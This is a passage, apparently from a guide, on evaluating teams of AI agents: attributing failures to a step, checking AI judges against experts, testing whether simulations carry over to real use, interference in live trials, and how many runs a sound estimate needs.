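The council could have a model read all of the report team's traces and quote anything odd. A person should then read those passages, along with some traces in which the model found nothing. Striking patterns sometimes arise by chance, so the council should then define the new behaviour and count it in fresh runs. Counting it only in the traces where someone first noticed it would probably make it seem more common than it is.

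### Which agent erred, and at which step?

Reviewers may label every problem in a failed run and still not know which one caused the failure. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, explains that one invented fact or misdirected message can spread through later exchanges until its origin is hard to see. Automated failure attribution aims to identify the responsible agent and the step where it erred, which Shapley values can't do.

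In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the "decisive error", the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If no single correction would have been enough, they choose the one that would have helped most. In one example, a team had to find a missing character in a computer program. An agent returned incomplete definitions from the web at step 8, the coordinator passed them on without checking at step 9, and a third agent made up a solution based on them at step 12. Correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped, but the method identified step 12 as decisive because correcting it helped most.

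They tested their method on Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs with the decisive step marked in each trace. They also re-ran earlier methods on the same six models. The table shows the average share of traces in which each method identified the right step.

| Method | Shorter traces (8.7 steps on average) | Longer traces (51.6 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole trace at once (2025) | 20.8% | 3.7% |
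| Judge one step at a time (2025) | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| Repeatedly halve the trace (2025) | 25.1% | 8.3% |
| ECHO (2025) | 32.3% | 16.7% |
| DCFA (2026) | 44.8% | 20.7% |

With the best model for each set, DCFA found the right step in 53.2% of the shorter traces and 24.1% of the longer ones. That is far better than guessing, which would be right about 2% of the time in a 52-step trace, but DCFA still picks the wrong step in about three out of four long traces. The evidence of progress on the long traces is weak because there are only 58 of them. Using GPT-5, DCFA got 14 right and ECHO got 9.

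A more serious difficulty for a task without a benchmark is that DCFA uses the correct answer to estimate how much each correction would improve the outcome, and the council has no such answer for the bypass report. A specialist's note on what is wrong with the report might serve instead, but these results don't show how well the method would then work. DCFA also never reruns the agents with the corrections, and instead has a language model estimate what would have happened.

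For an important failure, the evaluator can restore the team to its state just before the suspected step, correct that step, and let the agents continue. Because the agents' behaviour varies, the evaluator should do this several times, and also rerun from the same state several times without the correction. If 8 of 10 corrected runs produce a sound report and only 2 of 10 uncorrected ones do, the step probably mattered. These reruns take more computation than asking a model to read the trace, and someone still has to judge the 20 reports.

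The decisive error in a run isn't always the best one to fix. Suppose a research agent misreads a table of traffic counts and a checking agent overlooks the mistake. Correcting either error would have saved the report, and the researcher's error is the decisive one because it came first. But if the researcher makes many different mistakes and the checker never looks at tables, changing the checker's instructions may be more useful.

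## How far can AI judges and human experts be trusted?

After evaluators rerun a team of agents from a suspected mistake, someone must still decide whether each new report is sound. This may take a specialist two days, so evaluators increasingly use an AI model instead. Both make mistakes, and nobody can count them directly without an answer key. But evaluators can measure how often an AI judge agrees with specialists and how often specialists agree with one another.

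### A rubric for the bypass report

A rubric is a written list of criteria, each worth a number of points. The council could use this one for the bypass report. The last column gives a specialist's verdicts on one draft.

| Criterion | Points | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Every traffic count matches the source cited for it | +5 | Yes |
| The report names a comparable town without a bypass and explains why it is comparable | +4 | Partly |
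| The estimate is a range, with reasons for its width | +3 | Partly |
| The report considers other influences on traffic, such as new housing | +2 | No |
| The conclusion depends on a claim with no source or calculation | −4 | Yes |

The highest possible score is 14. If "partly" counts for half the points, the draft gets 5 + 2 + 1.5 + 0 − 4 = 4.5 points, or 32%. If "partly" counted as "no", the draft would get 1 point (7%), and if it counted as "yes", 8 points (57%). The evaluator should therefore decide how to score "partly" before anyone reads a report.

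The rubric follows the pattern of *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 2,593 criteria for judging answers to 101 research questions. One person drafted the criteria for each question, a second sent them back until they were good enough, and a third made the final changes. In one illustration, a draft criterion was whether a report on social media covered "different stuff like politics". The final version requires at least five areas of society, such as mental health and the economy. Readers will apply the final wording more consistently, but a report that covers only four areas loses five points, however well it covers them.

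The collection took more than 2,800 hours of work, or about 28 hours per question. That much work may be worthwhile for a test that many developers will reuse, but not for a question the council will ask once. The council could reuse general criteria about sources and arithmetic and write only two or three new ones for each question.

Adding up points also lets strengths offset a serious fault. A report with an invented traffic count would lose only 5 of the 14 points. Sharma and colleagues separate mandatory criteria from optional ones, and the council could likewise fail any report that contains an invented count, whatever its total score.

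### Choices, panels and tools

Asking a judge to choose the better of two reports removes the need for a points scale, but the judge will pick a winner even if both are bad. A panel reduces the effect of one judge's mistakes, though it helps less if the judges run on models that make the same mistakes. Disagreement within the panel also shows which reports most need a specialist's review.

A judge with tools can open each cited page, compare the figures and redo the arithmetic. Other people can repeat these checks and see from the log whether the judge opened the page. Tools help less with deciding whether two towns are similar enough to compare.

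### How close AI judges come to experts

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared AI judges' scores with experts' scores on four kinds of work: 235 school essays, 48 answers to specialised biology questions, 596 responses to harmful requests, and the logs of agents trying to order DNA through a company's interface.

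The simplest of the five methods, which put the whole rubric and the work into one prompt, was the most reliable overall. In the other four, a model rewrote the rubric first, judged one item at a time, split the criteria into a weighted hierarchy, or used a prompt that software had tuned on invented examples. Judging items separately was not consistently more accurate, but it shows the council which criterion a report failed.

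In the study's main result, the average gap between the AI's score and the experts' was 9 to 25 percentage points smaller with the single rubric than with baseline AI judges. The baselines also used single rubrics but ran on smaller models, so the improvement probably came from more capable judges. The evidence for keeping the method simple comes instead from the comparison of the five methods.

In several cases, the single-rubric judge also matched or beat non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. The non-experts were three administrative assistants, who graded a sample of the essays, and three research assistants with at most an introductory college course in biology, who graded the biology answers. Matching them does not show that an AI judge could replace a biologist. However, the AI judges were models of the GPT-4.1 generation, and newer ones may do better.

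Evaluators should test a new judge on the kind of work it will grade. *Idea2Plan* (2025), a benchmark in which models turn research ideas into plans, includes a separate set of expert annotations for this purpose.

### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are harder to judge than school essays because nobody knows how the research will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer.

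An AI model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They scored alone, discussed disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart, and that researcher's preference became the label.

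The best model, Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Fable 5's lead over chance is also narrow, since random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. The results are even less certain because the pairs draw on only 50 proposals and so aren't independent.

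### What the human figure reveals about the labels

The 77% estimate comes from comparing the labels with the scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the label. If experts disagree with 23% of the labels, some are probably wrong.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers each identify it with probability q, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

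q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77,

which gives q ≈ 0.87. About 13% of the labels would then be wrong, and a perfect judge would score only 87%. A model that matched 60% of the labels would be choosing the better proposal about 64% of the time.

The labels could be less accurate than this if the researchers share a bias, because they would then agree more often than they are right. The labels could also be more accurate, because the researchers who assigned them were strongly confident and those who checked them may not have been.

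The 77% also applies only to fairly clear cases. Baig and colleagues found that, across all confidence levels, researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, and it rose further when the two scores had to be at least two points apart. For most other pairs, the researchers had almost no shared preference for a model to predict.

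Transcripts of the discussions, which an AI model helped to classify, suggest why. In 17% of the disagreements, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading or a search could resolve these. But 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21% came from different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty matter. In that last group, neither researcher is necessarily wrong. The council can avoid some disagreements of this kind by deciding which qualities it values before the specialists start.

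The researchers also worked quickly. The schedule in *TASTE* allowed 150 minutes for reading and discussing 15 proposals, or ten minutes each. A commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong made a similar estimate, and objected that the models could not search the web. Both the people and the models might have reached different conclusions with more time and better tools.

Experimental results, when available, are a firmer standard than expert preferences. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent carried them out, and the model used the results to design the next ones. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

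The two benchmarks measure different skills. The models in *TasteVal* could learn from each result, while those in *TASTE* had to judge a proposal without seeing any results. A model that disagrees with experts about proposals may still be good at research, so low agreement alone doesn't prove poor judgement.

### Order, length and authorship

Features unrelated to quality can influence a judge. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of two proposals, models changed their stated probability of preferring one by up to 25 percentage points. For example, a judge might put the chance that the team's report is better at 70% when that report comes first and 45% when it comes second, so an evaluator who always put it first would count a win for the team.

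Asking in both orders and averaging the answers gives 57.5%. Averaging removes a constant preference for one position but doesn't make the judge better at telling the two options apart. Models whose answers depended more on the order tended to match fewer labels, even after averaging.

The models also gave too much weight to the question that prompted a proposal, despite instructions not to focus on it. When two proposals answered the same question, the question appeared to drive 42% of the models' predictions, judging by their explanations. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but in a test of only 18 pairs.

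AI judges can also favour longer answers and their own work, as Dev and colleagues note. The council therefore shouldn't rely on a judge that runs on the same model as the researcher.

To test an AI judge for length bias, an evaluator can pad some reports with repetition and see whether their scores rise. Testing whether the judge favors reports written by its own model requires specialists' grades, because those reports may actually be better. If the judge scores them well above the specialists' grades but gives other reports scores close to the specialists', it is probably biased.

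### Correcting a pass rate

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can correct for it. Suppose the judge passes 70% of the team's reports. Specialists have graded a sample, which shows that the judge accepts 90% of good reports and rejects 60% of bad ones. If p is the true share of good reports, then

0.70 = 0.90p + (1 − 0.60)(1 − p).

The first term covers the good reports that the judge accepts, and the second covers the bad ones that it fails to reject. In general, if q is the pass rate, a the share of good reports accepted and r the share of bad reports rejected,

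p = (q + r − 1) / (a + r − 1).

In this case, p = (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%. Out of 100 reports, the judge passes 54 of the 60 good ones and 16 of the 40 bad ones, for a total of 70. The correction helps with judging the team but not with deciding which reports to publish, because it does not identify the 16 bad reports that passed.

The denominator measures how well the judge separates good reports from bad ones. At 0.50, an error of 5 percentage points in the pass rate becomes an error of 10 points in p. If the judge classified only 60% of good reports and 60% of bad ones correctly, the denominator would be 0.20 and the same error would become 25 points. If the judge accepted good and bad reports at the same rate, the denominator would be zero and the pass rate would contain no information about quality.

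The evaluator should record both a and r, because overall agreement depends on the mix of good and bad reports. The judge in this example agrees with specialists on 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of reports. If 90% of the reports were good, it would agree on 87%, even though it judged no better.

The two rates can also change when the reports do. Suppose a new version of the team still produces 60% good reports but writes more persuasively, so the judge rejects only 35% of the bad ones. The pass rate rises to 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 65% = 80%. With the old error rates, the formula gives (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50 = 80%, so the new version appears 20 points better than the old one. Specialists would have to grade some of the new reports to reveal the mistake. The same grades can also correct the judge's scores directly.

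In RAND's study, school pupils wrote the essays, and Mistral-7B, a small and now old model, wrote the biology answers. A judge that recognises their mistakes may miss subtler ones in a report by a current model.

If the judge passed only 35% of a batch, the formula would give an impossible result of −10%, because with these error rates the judge should pass about 40% of reports even if all of them are bad. Such a result means that either the sample was small and the low pass rate was due to chance, or the error rates no longer apply.

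### Reports that experts cannot fully check

All these corrections treat the specialists' grades as the truth, but specialists can check only part of a long report. If ten of a report's 200 claims are false, a specialist who checks 20 claims at random has about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten. Checking the claims that matter most to the conclusion is a better use of the time, but it doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate. Neither approach will reveal an important fact that the report left out.

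Novel work is also hard to judge because a specialist's experience may not cover it. The researchers in *TASTE* had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and some of the proposals they rated were outside their areas. Baig and colleagues recommend matching experts to narrower topics. For the bypass report, a traffic engineer could assess the comparison between towns, and a statistician could check the estimate.

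Someone must also judge whether the parts support the conclusion. For an unfamiliar argument, the council could ask two specialists to reach separate verdicts and then explain their reasons to each other. If they still disagree after correcting any misreadings, the council should see both verdicts, because an average would hide the disagreement.

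## Do results from simulations and live trials carry over to full use?

The success of some agents depends entirely on how others respond to them, so specialists can't grade their output before anyone acts on it, as they can with a report. Suppose the stallholders on a market square want agents that reset their prices every hour. Whether a stall will sell more depends on the customers and on what the other stalls charge, so nobody can tell from a list of prices. An evaluator can test the agents in a simulated market, on some of the real stalls, or both, but the result may not hold once every stall uses them.

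### Looking real and working for the right reasons

An evaluator can calculate the best possible result in a simulated market, but not in a real one. The result carries over to a real market only if the simulation is accurate in the respects that matter for the decision, a property simulation researchers call *operational validity*. In a test of pricing agents, for example, simulated customers have to react to a price rise about as strongly as real customers do, but they don't have to chat like them.

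Whether simulation results carry over also depends on what the language models represent. The pricing agents can be the same programs the stallholders will later use, so nobody has to show that they resemble people. But if language models also play the customers, someone has to show that they behave like real customers. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that in auctions where buyers and sellers both name prices, markets of language-model agents settled at the competitive price less reliably than markets of people. That is a defect if the agents stand in for human traders, but a useful warning if agents will do the trading.

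Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed how researchers check simulations of human social behaviour that use language-model agents. A database search in March 2025 returned 209 records. After following up reference lists and screening, they kept 35 papers in which several agents interacted. Fifteen relied only on subjective checks, and 22 used them as the main evidence. Typically, researchers, paid raters or another AI model judged whether the behaviour looked believable, or the researchers argued that the outcome resembled a familiar pattern such as an echo chamber. Most of the papers reported a single run. One person classified all the papers. The field has grown a great deal since the review, so the proportions describe its early years.

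Believability ratings are weak evidence. Larooij and Törnberg cite research showing that untrained people struggle to tell AI text from human text, while statistical comparisons find clear differences. A more basic problem is that the ratings often measure the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to show how posts spread on a social network, natural-sounding posts don't show that the agents share them as people would. In one simulation of Reddit, early likes and dislikes swayed the agents more than they sway people. A simulated customer could likewise give a sensible explanation for switching bakers and still switch over a five-cent difference that real customers would ignore.

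*When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) points out that calling an agent a "self-interested seller" does not establish that it maximises profit. To find out, the evaluator has to offer the agent deals with known costs and see which it accepts. The paper also warns that a new rule may seem to improve a market when the real cause is a clearer output format introduced with it. Testing the format without the rule would separate their effects.

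### Matching several patterns at once

Even a simulation that reproduces a real pattern may reproduce it for the wrong reason. Suppose the average price on the real square falls every afternoon. In one simulation it falls because sellers don't want food to spoil overnight, and in another because each seller copies its cheapest neighbour. Both simulations match the pattern, but the new agents are more likely to start a price war if sellers copy one another.

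Ecologists address this problem with *pattern-oriented modelling*, set out as a general strategy in *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005). The method requires a simulation to reproduce several observed patterns at once, preferably of different kinds and at different scales. On the square, the evaluator could also look at candles, which don't spoil. If several stalls sell candles and their prices stay level all afternoon, copying is a poor explanation.

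*Modelling Skylarks (Alauda arvensis) to Predict Impacts of Changes in Land Management* (Topping, Odderskær and Kahlert, 2013) tested a simulation of skylarks on Danish farmland against real data collected over 13 years. The data covered where the birds lived and how densely, how well they bred, and how the number of territories changed over the season. *Temporal plasticity in habitat selection criteria explains patterns of animal dispersal* used nine patterns from radio-tracked animals, including seven numerical estimates and two yes-or-no comparisons between males and females.

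Matching several patterns is stronger evidence for a simulation than matching one. If a wrong simulation has a 30% chance of matching each pattern, and the patterns are independent, its chance of matching five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. The gain is much smaller when the patterns are nearly the same, like the average and the median price. Patterns that the evaluator used to tune the simulation are also weaker evidence, so it makes sense to leave a few out of the tuning.

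*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models weaken this method. Researchers can inspect the explicit rules of a traditional simulation and reject them one by one. A language model's decision process is hard to inspect because it is encoded in the model's weights, so a serious flaw can go unnoticed while the simulation produces plausible totals.

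Despite this loss, an evaluator can still intervene. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) recommends changing the supposed cause, measuring what happens, and then checking that the effect persists with other models and wordings. In the simulated market, the evaluator could hide the neighbours' prices from the sellers. If prices still fall every afternoon, copying wasn't necessary for the fall. Taillandier and colleagues propose a related test, in which simple agents make each choice as often as the language models did but ignore one another. If the same overall pattern appears, the agents' interaction probably doesn't explain it. Both tests identify the mechanism in the simulation, but the evaluator needs data from the real square to tell whether the same mechanism operates there.

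### Robustness audits

A simulation's result can also depend on choices that nobody thought important. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues called on researchers to vary such choices before drawing conclusions. They did so in two simulations, with 30 runs per condition and GPT-5.2 as the main model.

One simulation was a ten-round, two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted and replied on a social network for 15 rounds. The main measure in the table for the social network is the share of interactions between agents on the same side, weighted by how often they interacted.

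| Simulation | What changed | Result with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Layout of the agents' description | Cooperation differed by up to 76 percentage points |
| Game | Moral wording of the instructions | More cooperation |
| Game | Layout of the record of past rounds | Most differences in cooperation below 10 points |
| Network | How far like-minded agents were already connected | Same-side share of 46%, 54% or 54% |
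| Network | Which side held the best-connected positions | Same-side share from 69% to 76% |
| Network | Ten recommended posts instead of five | Same-side share rose from 54% to 57% |
| Network | How often agents were active, or how much they remembered | No significant difference |

The most worrying difference came from the layout of the agents' description. All the agents were described as strategic and out to maximise their own payoff, but pairs that received this as a bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than pairs that received it as a paragraph. A researcher who tried only one layout could have published the conclusion that agents cooperate or that they don't, depending on which one they chose.

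The effect also varied by model. The largest gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Someone who tested only DeepSeek would have thought the layout was harmless. Newer models may be less sensitive to layout, but that needs testing.

Results can change for legitimate reasons. Connections between like-minded people plausibly strengthen echo chambers, so the network results mainly show under what conditions a claim holds. The layout of a description has no counterpart in society, so a result that depends on it is an artefact. Ye and colleagues ask researchers to decide which kind of change they are making before they test it.

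Sensitivity to wording means something different in agents that will go into real use. If rewording the simulated customers' descriptions changes which pricing agent does best, the simulation is unreliable. But if rewording the pricing agent's own instructions changes its prices, the stallholders have learned that a small edit to those instructions later could upset the market.

Ye and colleagues concede that nobody can test everything, and they would require the most testing of simulations that guide policy and the least of those that only suggest ideas. Even a simulation that passes an audit can produce a stable but wrong result, for example if every model exaggerates how much shoppers care about price.

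### The case for simulating anyway

One attraction of simulations is that they can be repeated 1,000 times, which no town could do with real markets at any price. The cost depends on the model. Larooij and Törnberg work through a simulation with 100 agents, each interacting ten times per step for 100 steps. One run takes 100,000 model calls, which at 100 tokens in and 100 out cost about $5 with the cheapest OpenAI model of June 2025. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten repetitions of every combination, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. With the larger GPT-4.1, a run cost $100, so the whole set would cost $100,000 (the review gives half a million, which doesn't fit its own prices).

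Simulations also let agents fail safely. The evaluator can cut off a supplier, give one agent a false price feed or let two agents undercut each other until the price of bread reaches zero. These failures may never happen in the real market, but finding them takes little effort, and the stallholders can add safeguards such as a minimum price before the agents handle real money.

A third use of simulation is to change one thing and hold the rest fixed when a real experiment is impossible. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated six AI developers with an evaluator, a regulator, the media, funders and 51 groups of customers. They compared public benchmarks with ones whose contents the evaluator kept private. Keeping the contents private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They present this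 as a hypothesis for others to test, not a forecast. They also ran the simulation with simple rules in place of language models, which let them repeat it many more times, and used the language-model runs mainly to read the actors' reasons.

Forecasting is harder, and Taillandier and colleagues consider precise numerical predictions from these simulations unsupported. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) tested this at Amazon by simulating 67 past experiments on marketing material, such as banners. Each simulation used 1,000 agents, every one based on a real customer who had taken part in the experiment. The simulated effects were much too large. Their direction was right in about 47 of the 67 experiments (70%), while always guessing that the new version was better would have been right in about 38.

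The real results were noisy too. Hut and Masoero estimate that repeating one of the original experiments would have shown an effect in the same direction only 69% of the time, so these data could hardly have shown that the simulation was good at picking winners. The sizes of the predicted effects were easier to correct. Hut and Masoero had the agents predict what customers had done before each experiment, which was already known, and used the errors to adjust the later predictions. On 16 of the experiments, this cut the squared error about 77-fold.

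Such corrections depend on the new case resembling the old ones. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) argues that nobody can verify simulated responses to a truly novel change, the case where a simulation would be most useful. It recommends using simulations to complement real experiments. The simulated customers in Hut and Masoero's study also acted separately, and a market of competing agents can fail in more ways.

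### When one agent's gain is another's loss

The usual live trial is an A/B test, in which the evaluator randomly assigns each user to the old or new version and compares the two groups' results. The comparison is valid only if each user's result doesn't depend on which version other users have. When it does, statisticians call this *interference*. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) distinguishes social interference, where people influence those they are connected to, from competitive interference, where a change for one seller affects its rivals. Facebook has reported both in its experiments on ranking content.

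Interference is likely when agents interact. Suppose a market has 100 stalls that each sell €100 of goods a day, and customers' total spending is fixed at €10,000 a day. Half the stalls, picked at random, get new pricing agents. Their sales rise by 10% to €110 each, all of it taken from the stalls with old agents, whose sales fall to €90 each. The A/B test therefore shows a 22% advantage for the new agents (€110 against €90). Once all 100 stalls have the new agents, there are no stalls with old agents to take sales from, and each stall sells €100 a day again.

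A smaller trial doesn't help. If only ten stalls get the new agents and each again sells €110, the other 90 lose €100 between them and average €98.89. The measured advantage is 11%, which is close to the ten stalls' actual gain of 10% but just as wrong as an estimate of the gain from full adoption.

Each stallholder still has a reason to adopt the agents, since anyone who refuses loses sales. If the agents cost €2 a day, everyone adopts them and ends up €2 a day worse off. The A/B test correctly shows whether one stallholder should switch while half the others do, but the council wants to know whether the whole market should switch.

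Interference can also hide a benefit. Suppose half of a council's report teams get a better checker, which corrects errors in a database that all the teams use. The other teams' reports improve too, so the difference between the groups understates the checker's benefit.

### Randomising whole markets or whole weeks

The evaluator can measure the effect of full adoption by randomising whole markets. With 20 towns, every stall in ten randomly chosen towns would switch to the new agents, and stalls in the other ten would keep the old ones. In the example, average sales would be €100 in both groups, correctly showing that full adoption has no effect on average sales. The towns have to be far enough apart that customers don't travel between them, or the two groups will interfere with each other again.

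The price is precision. Stalls in the same town share its weather, wages and festivals, so 50 stalls in one town tell the evaluator much less than 50 stalls in different towns. If m is the number of stalls in each market and ρ is the correlation between the sales of two stalls in the same market, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 50 stalls in each market and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 1,000 stalls then provide about as much information as 170 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 2.4 times as wide as it would be if all 1,000 were independent. The margin narrows with more towns but hardly changes with more stalls in the same towns.

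A council with only one market can randomise over time instead, for example by drawing lots each week to decide whether all the stalls use the new agents or the old. This design, often called a *switchback*, compares the market with itself, so differences between towns no longer matter. But one week can affect the next. Customers who stocked up on cheap cheese buy less the following week, and agents with a memory may react to prices their rivals set under the other system. The evaluator can reset the agents' memories and ignore the first day or two of each week, but this leaves less data. Longer periods reduce the carry-over but leave fewer periods to compare. Neither fix would reveal an effect that takes months, such as customers giving up on the market.

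With enough towns, the evaluator can also vary the share of stalls that switch, say none, a quarter, half and all. In the example, stalls with the new agents would outsell the rest wherever both kinds were present, but total sales would be the same in every town. This would show directly that the agents were only moving sales between stalls.

### When better agents get harder work

A live trial can mislead even if users never affect one another, because people change what they ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example with two email-writing models. Both produce usable drafts for 90% of routine requests, but the new model's drafts are more often excellent. On difficult requests, the new model succeeds 70% of the time and the old one 30%.

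Each model starts with 100 users who make a routine request. Those who get an excellent draft come back with a difficult request, those who get an ordinary usable one make another routine request, and the rest leave. The old model then receives 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, and the new model 10 routine and 80 difficult. Their success rates in the second round are

old: (80 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.3) / 90 ≈ 83%,
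new: (10 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.7) / 90 ≈ 72%.

The old model averages about 87% over both rounds and the new one 81%, although the new model is at least as good at every kind of request. If both models had received the same set of requests, the new one would have scored higher. Li recommends reporting which tasks users brought as well as how the model did on each. A fall in the report team's share of sound reports may only mean that the council has started to trust the team with harder questions.

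### From simulation to full use

These methods have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to start with the one where a mistake would do the least harm. The stallholders could begin with the simulated market, where they look for failures, discard poor designs and set limits such as a minimum price. Before moving to the real market, the evaluator should write down what the simulation predicts will happen there, including total sales as well as the new agents' share. If those predictions are wrong, the simulation needs repair, however lifelike its customers are, but if they are right, the evaluator can place some trust in it when testing the next design.

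The agents can then run on live data, proposing prices while people continue to set the actual ones. This can show that agents misread stock lists or propose absurd prices, but not how customers would respond, since customers never see the proposed prices.

A limited trial can show that response. It should cover whole markets or whole weeks, with a cap on price changes and someone able to switch the agents off. Even a well-designed trial will probably miss rare failures, and results from a few weeks may reflect the system's novelty more than its lasting effect. The trial also can't show what happens when suppliers adjust, or when neighbouring towns adopt the same agents and all of them react to a shortage in the same way.

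Only full use reveals those effects, but by then there may be no towns left on the old system for comparison. If sales fall 5% after every town has switched, the cause could be the agents or a wet summer. The evaluator can avoid this problem by switching the towns in random order, a few each month, and leaving some on the old system until the slower effects have had time to appear. Those towns give up any benefit in the meantime, so the council has to decide how long the information is worth waiting for.

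Approval should also lapse when the market changes. Price-setting agents can charge much higher markups when they have fewer rivals, so a trial on a square with five bakers would be weak evidence of how the agents would behave there after two of the bakers had closed.

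## How many runs are enough?

A simulated market with 50 trading agents can produce thousands of prices in a single run, but those prices aren't independent. If one agent cuts its price in the first hour, its rivals may follow, and their later prices will partly depend on that cut. In another run, no agent might cut its price at all. An evaluator who wants to know how the market usually behaves therefore has to count each run as one test, however many prices it produces.

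### Many agents, few observations

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes the same mistake in computer networking. A researcher simulates a million data packets in one run and reports a tiny margin of error, but has only "one experimental unit, observed a million times". Krishnamachari recommends reducing each run to one number, such as its average price, and calculating the uncertainty from those numbers.

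Agents in the same run add some information if they behave differently from one another. The design effect for stalls in the same town, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, applies here too, where m is the number of agents in each run and ρ is the share of the total variation that lies between runs. With 20 runs of 50 agents and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 1,000 agents therefore give about as much information as 1,000 / 15.7 ≈ 64 independent observations. An evaluator who treated all 1,000 as independent would report a margin of error about a quarter as wide as it should be.

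If the correlation ρ between agents in the same run is 0.3, 20 runs are equivalent to at most 20 / 0.3 ≈ 67 independent observations, however many agents take part. If all the agents in a run do the same thing, ρ is 1 and the 1,000 agents are equivalent to 20 independent observations.

Nobody knows ρ in advance. In educational research, where pupils share a class, most values lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) estimated ρ for groups of eight copies of one model that discussed a budget for 30 rounds. Each copy answered a personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget before and after the discussion. The correlation between copies in the same run ranged from about −0.08 to 0.13. At the top of that range, the design effect is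 about 1.9 for eight agents and would be about 7.3 for 50.

Zheng and colleagues also found that copies' answers changed more with discussion than without it, by 1.68 points against 0.76 in one of two scenarios. But when copies spent the same number of calls writing alone, their answers changed by 1.45 points, and the difference between discussing and writing alone wasn't statistically significant. Conversation may therefore explain little of the change. Their advice to treat each interacting group as a single observation is still a sensible default, because it is safe whatever the correlation is.

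Even separate runs aren't always independent. If the report team keeps its notes from one question to the next, an early mistake can affect every later report. The evaluator then has to clear the notes between runs or count the whole series as one run.

### What 20 runs can show

Suppose specialists find that 14 of the report team's 20 reports are sound. The Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples, is

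(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, it runs from about 48% to 85%. The team could be wrong half the time or almost as good as the council hopes. With 500 runs and the same success rate, the interval would be about 66% to 74%.

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent often have large effects, which small samples can detect. By the usual approximation, an evaluator needs about a dozen runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 30% to 80%. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% takes about 290 runs of each version. At two days of a specialist's time per report, marking those runs would take about 580 days for each version.

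The mathematics experiment by Lattimer and colleagues used only 23 problems, so its success rates are imprecise. The 95% intervals are roughly 19% to 55% for the independent agents, 37% to 74% for the ordinary team and 58% to 90% for the best system. The best system was very probably better than the independent agents on problems of this kind, but its lead over the ordinary team is less certain. Since all three attempted the same problems, comparing their results problem by problem might be more conclusive.

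Large benchmarks don't remove the difficulty when the differences are small. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had three models attempt 500 programming tasks ten times each, with two harnesses and two settings for randomness, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If σ is the standard deviation between rounds and δ is the improvement to detect, the number of rounds needed for each version is about

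n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ².

With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine rounds, or 4,500 attempts. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 rounds.

### Average success and reliability

A team that succeeds 90% of the time on every question has only a 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% chance of succeeding in all of eight independent runs. That matters to a council that needs a sound report every week. But a 90% average could also come from a team that always succeeds on nine kinds of question and always fails on the tenth. If one kind is picked at random and repeated eight times, that team has a 90% chance of succeeding every time, and the council could stop giving it the tenth kind. An evaluator can tell these teams apart only by repeating the same questions.

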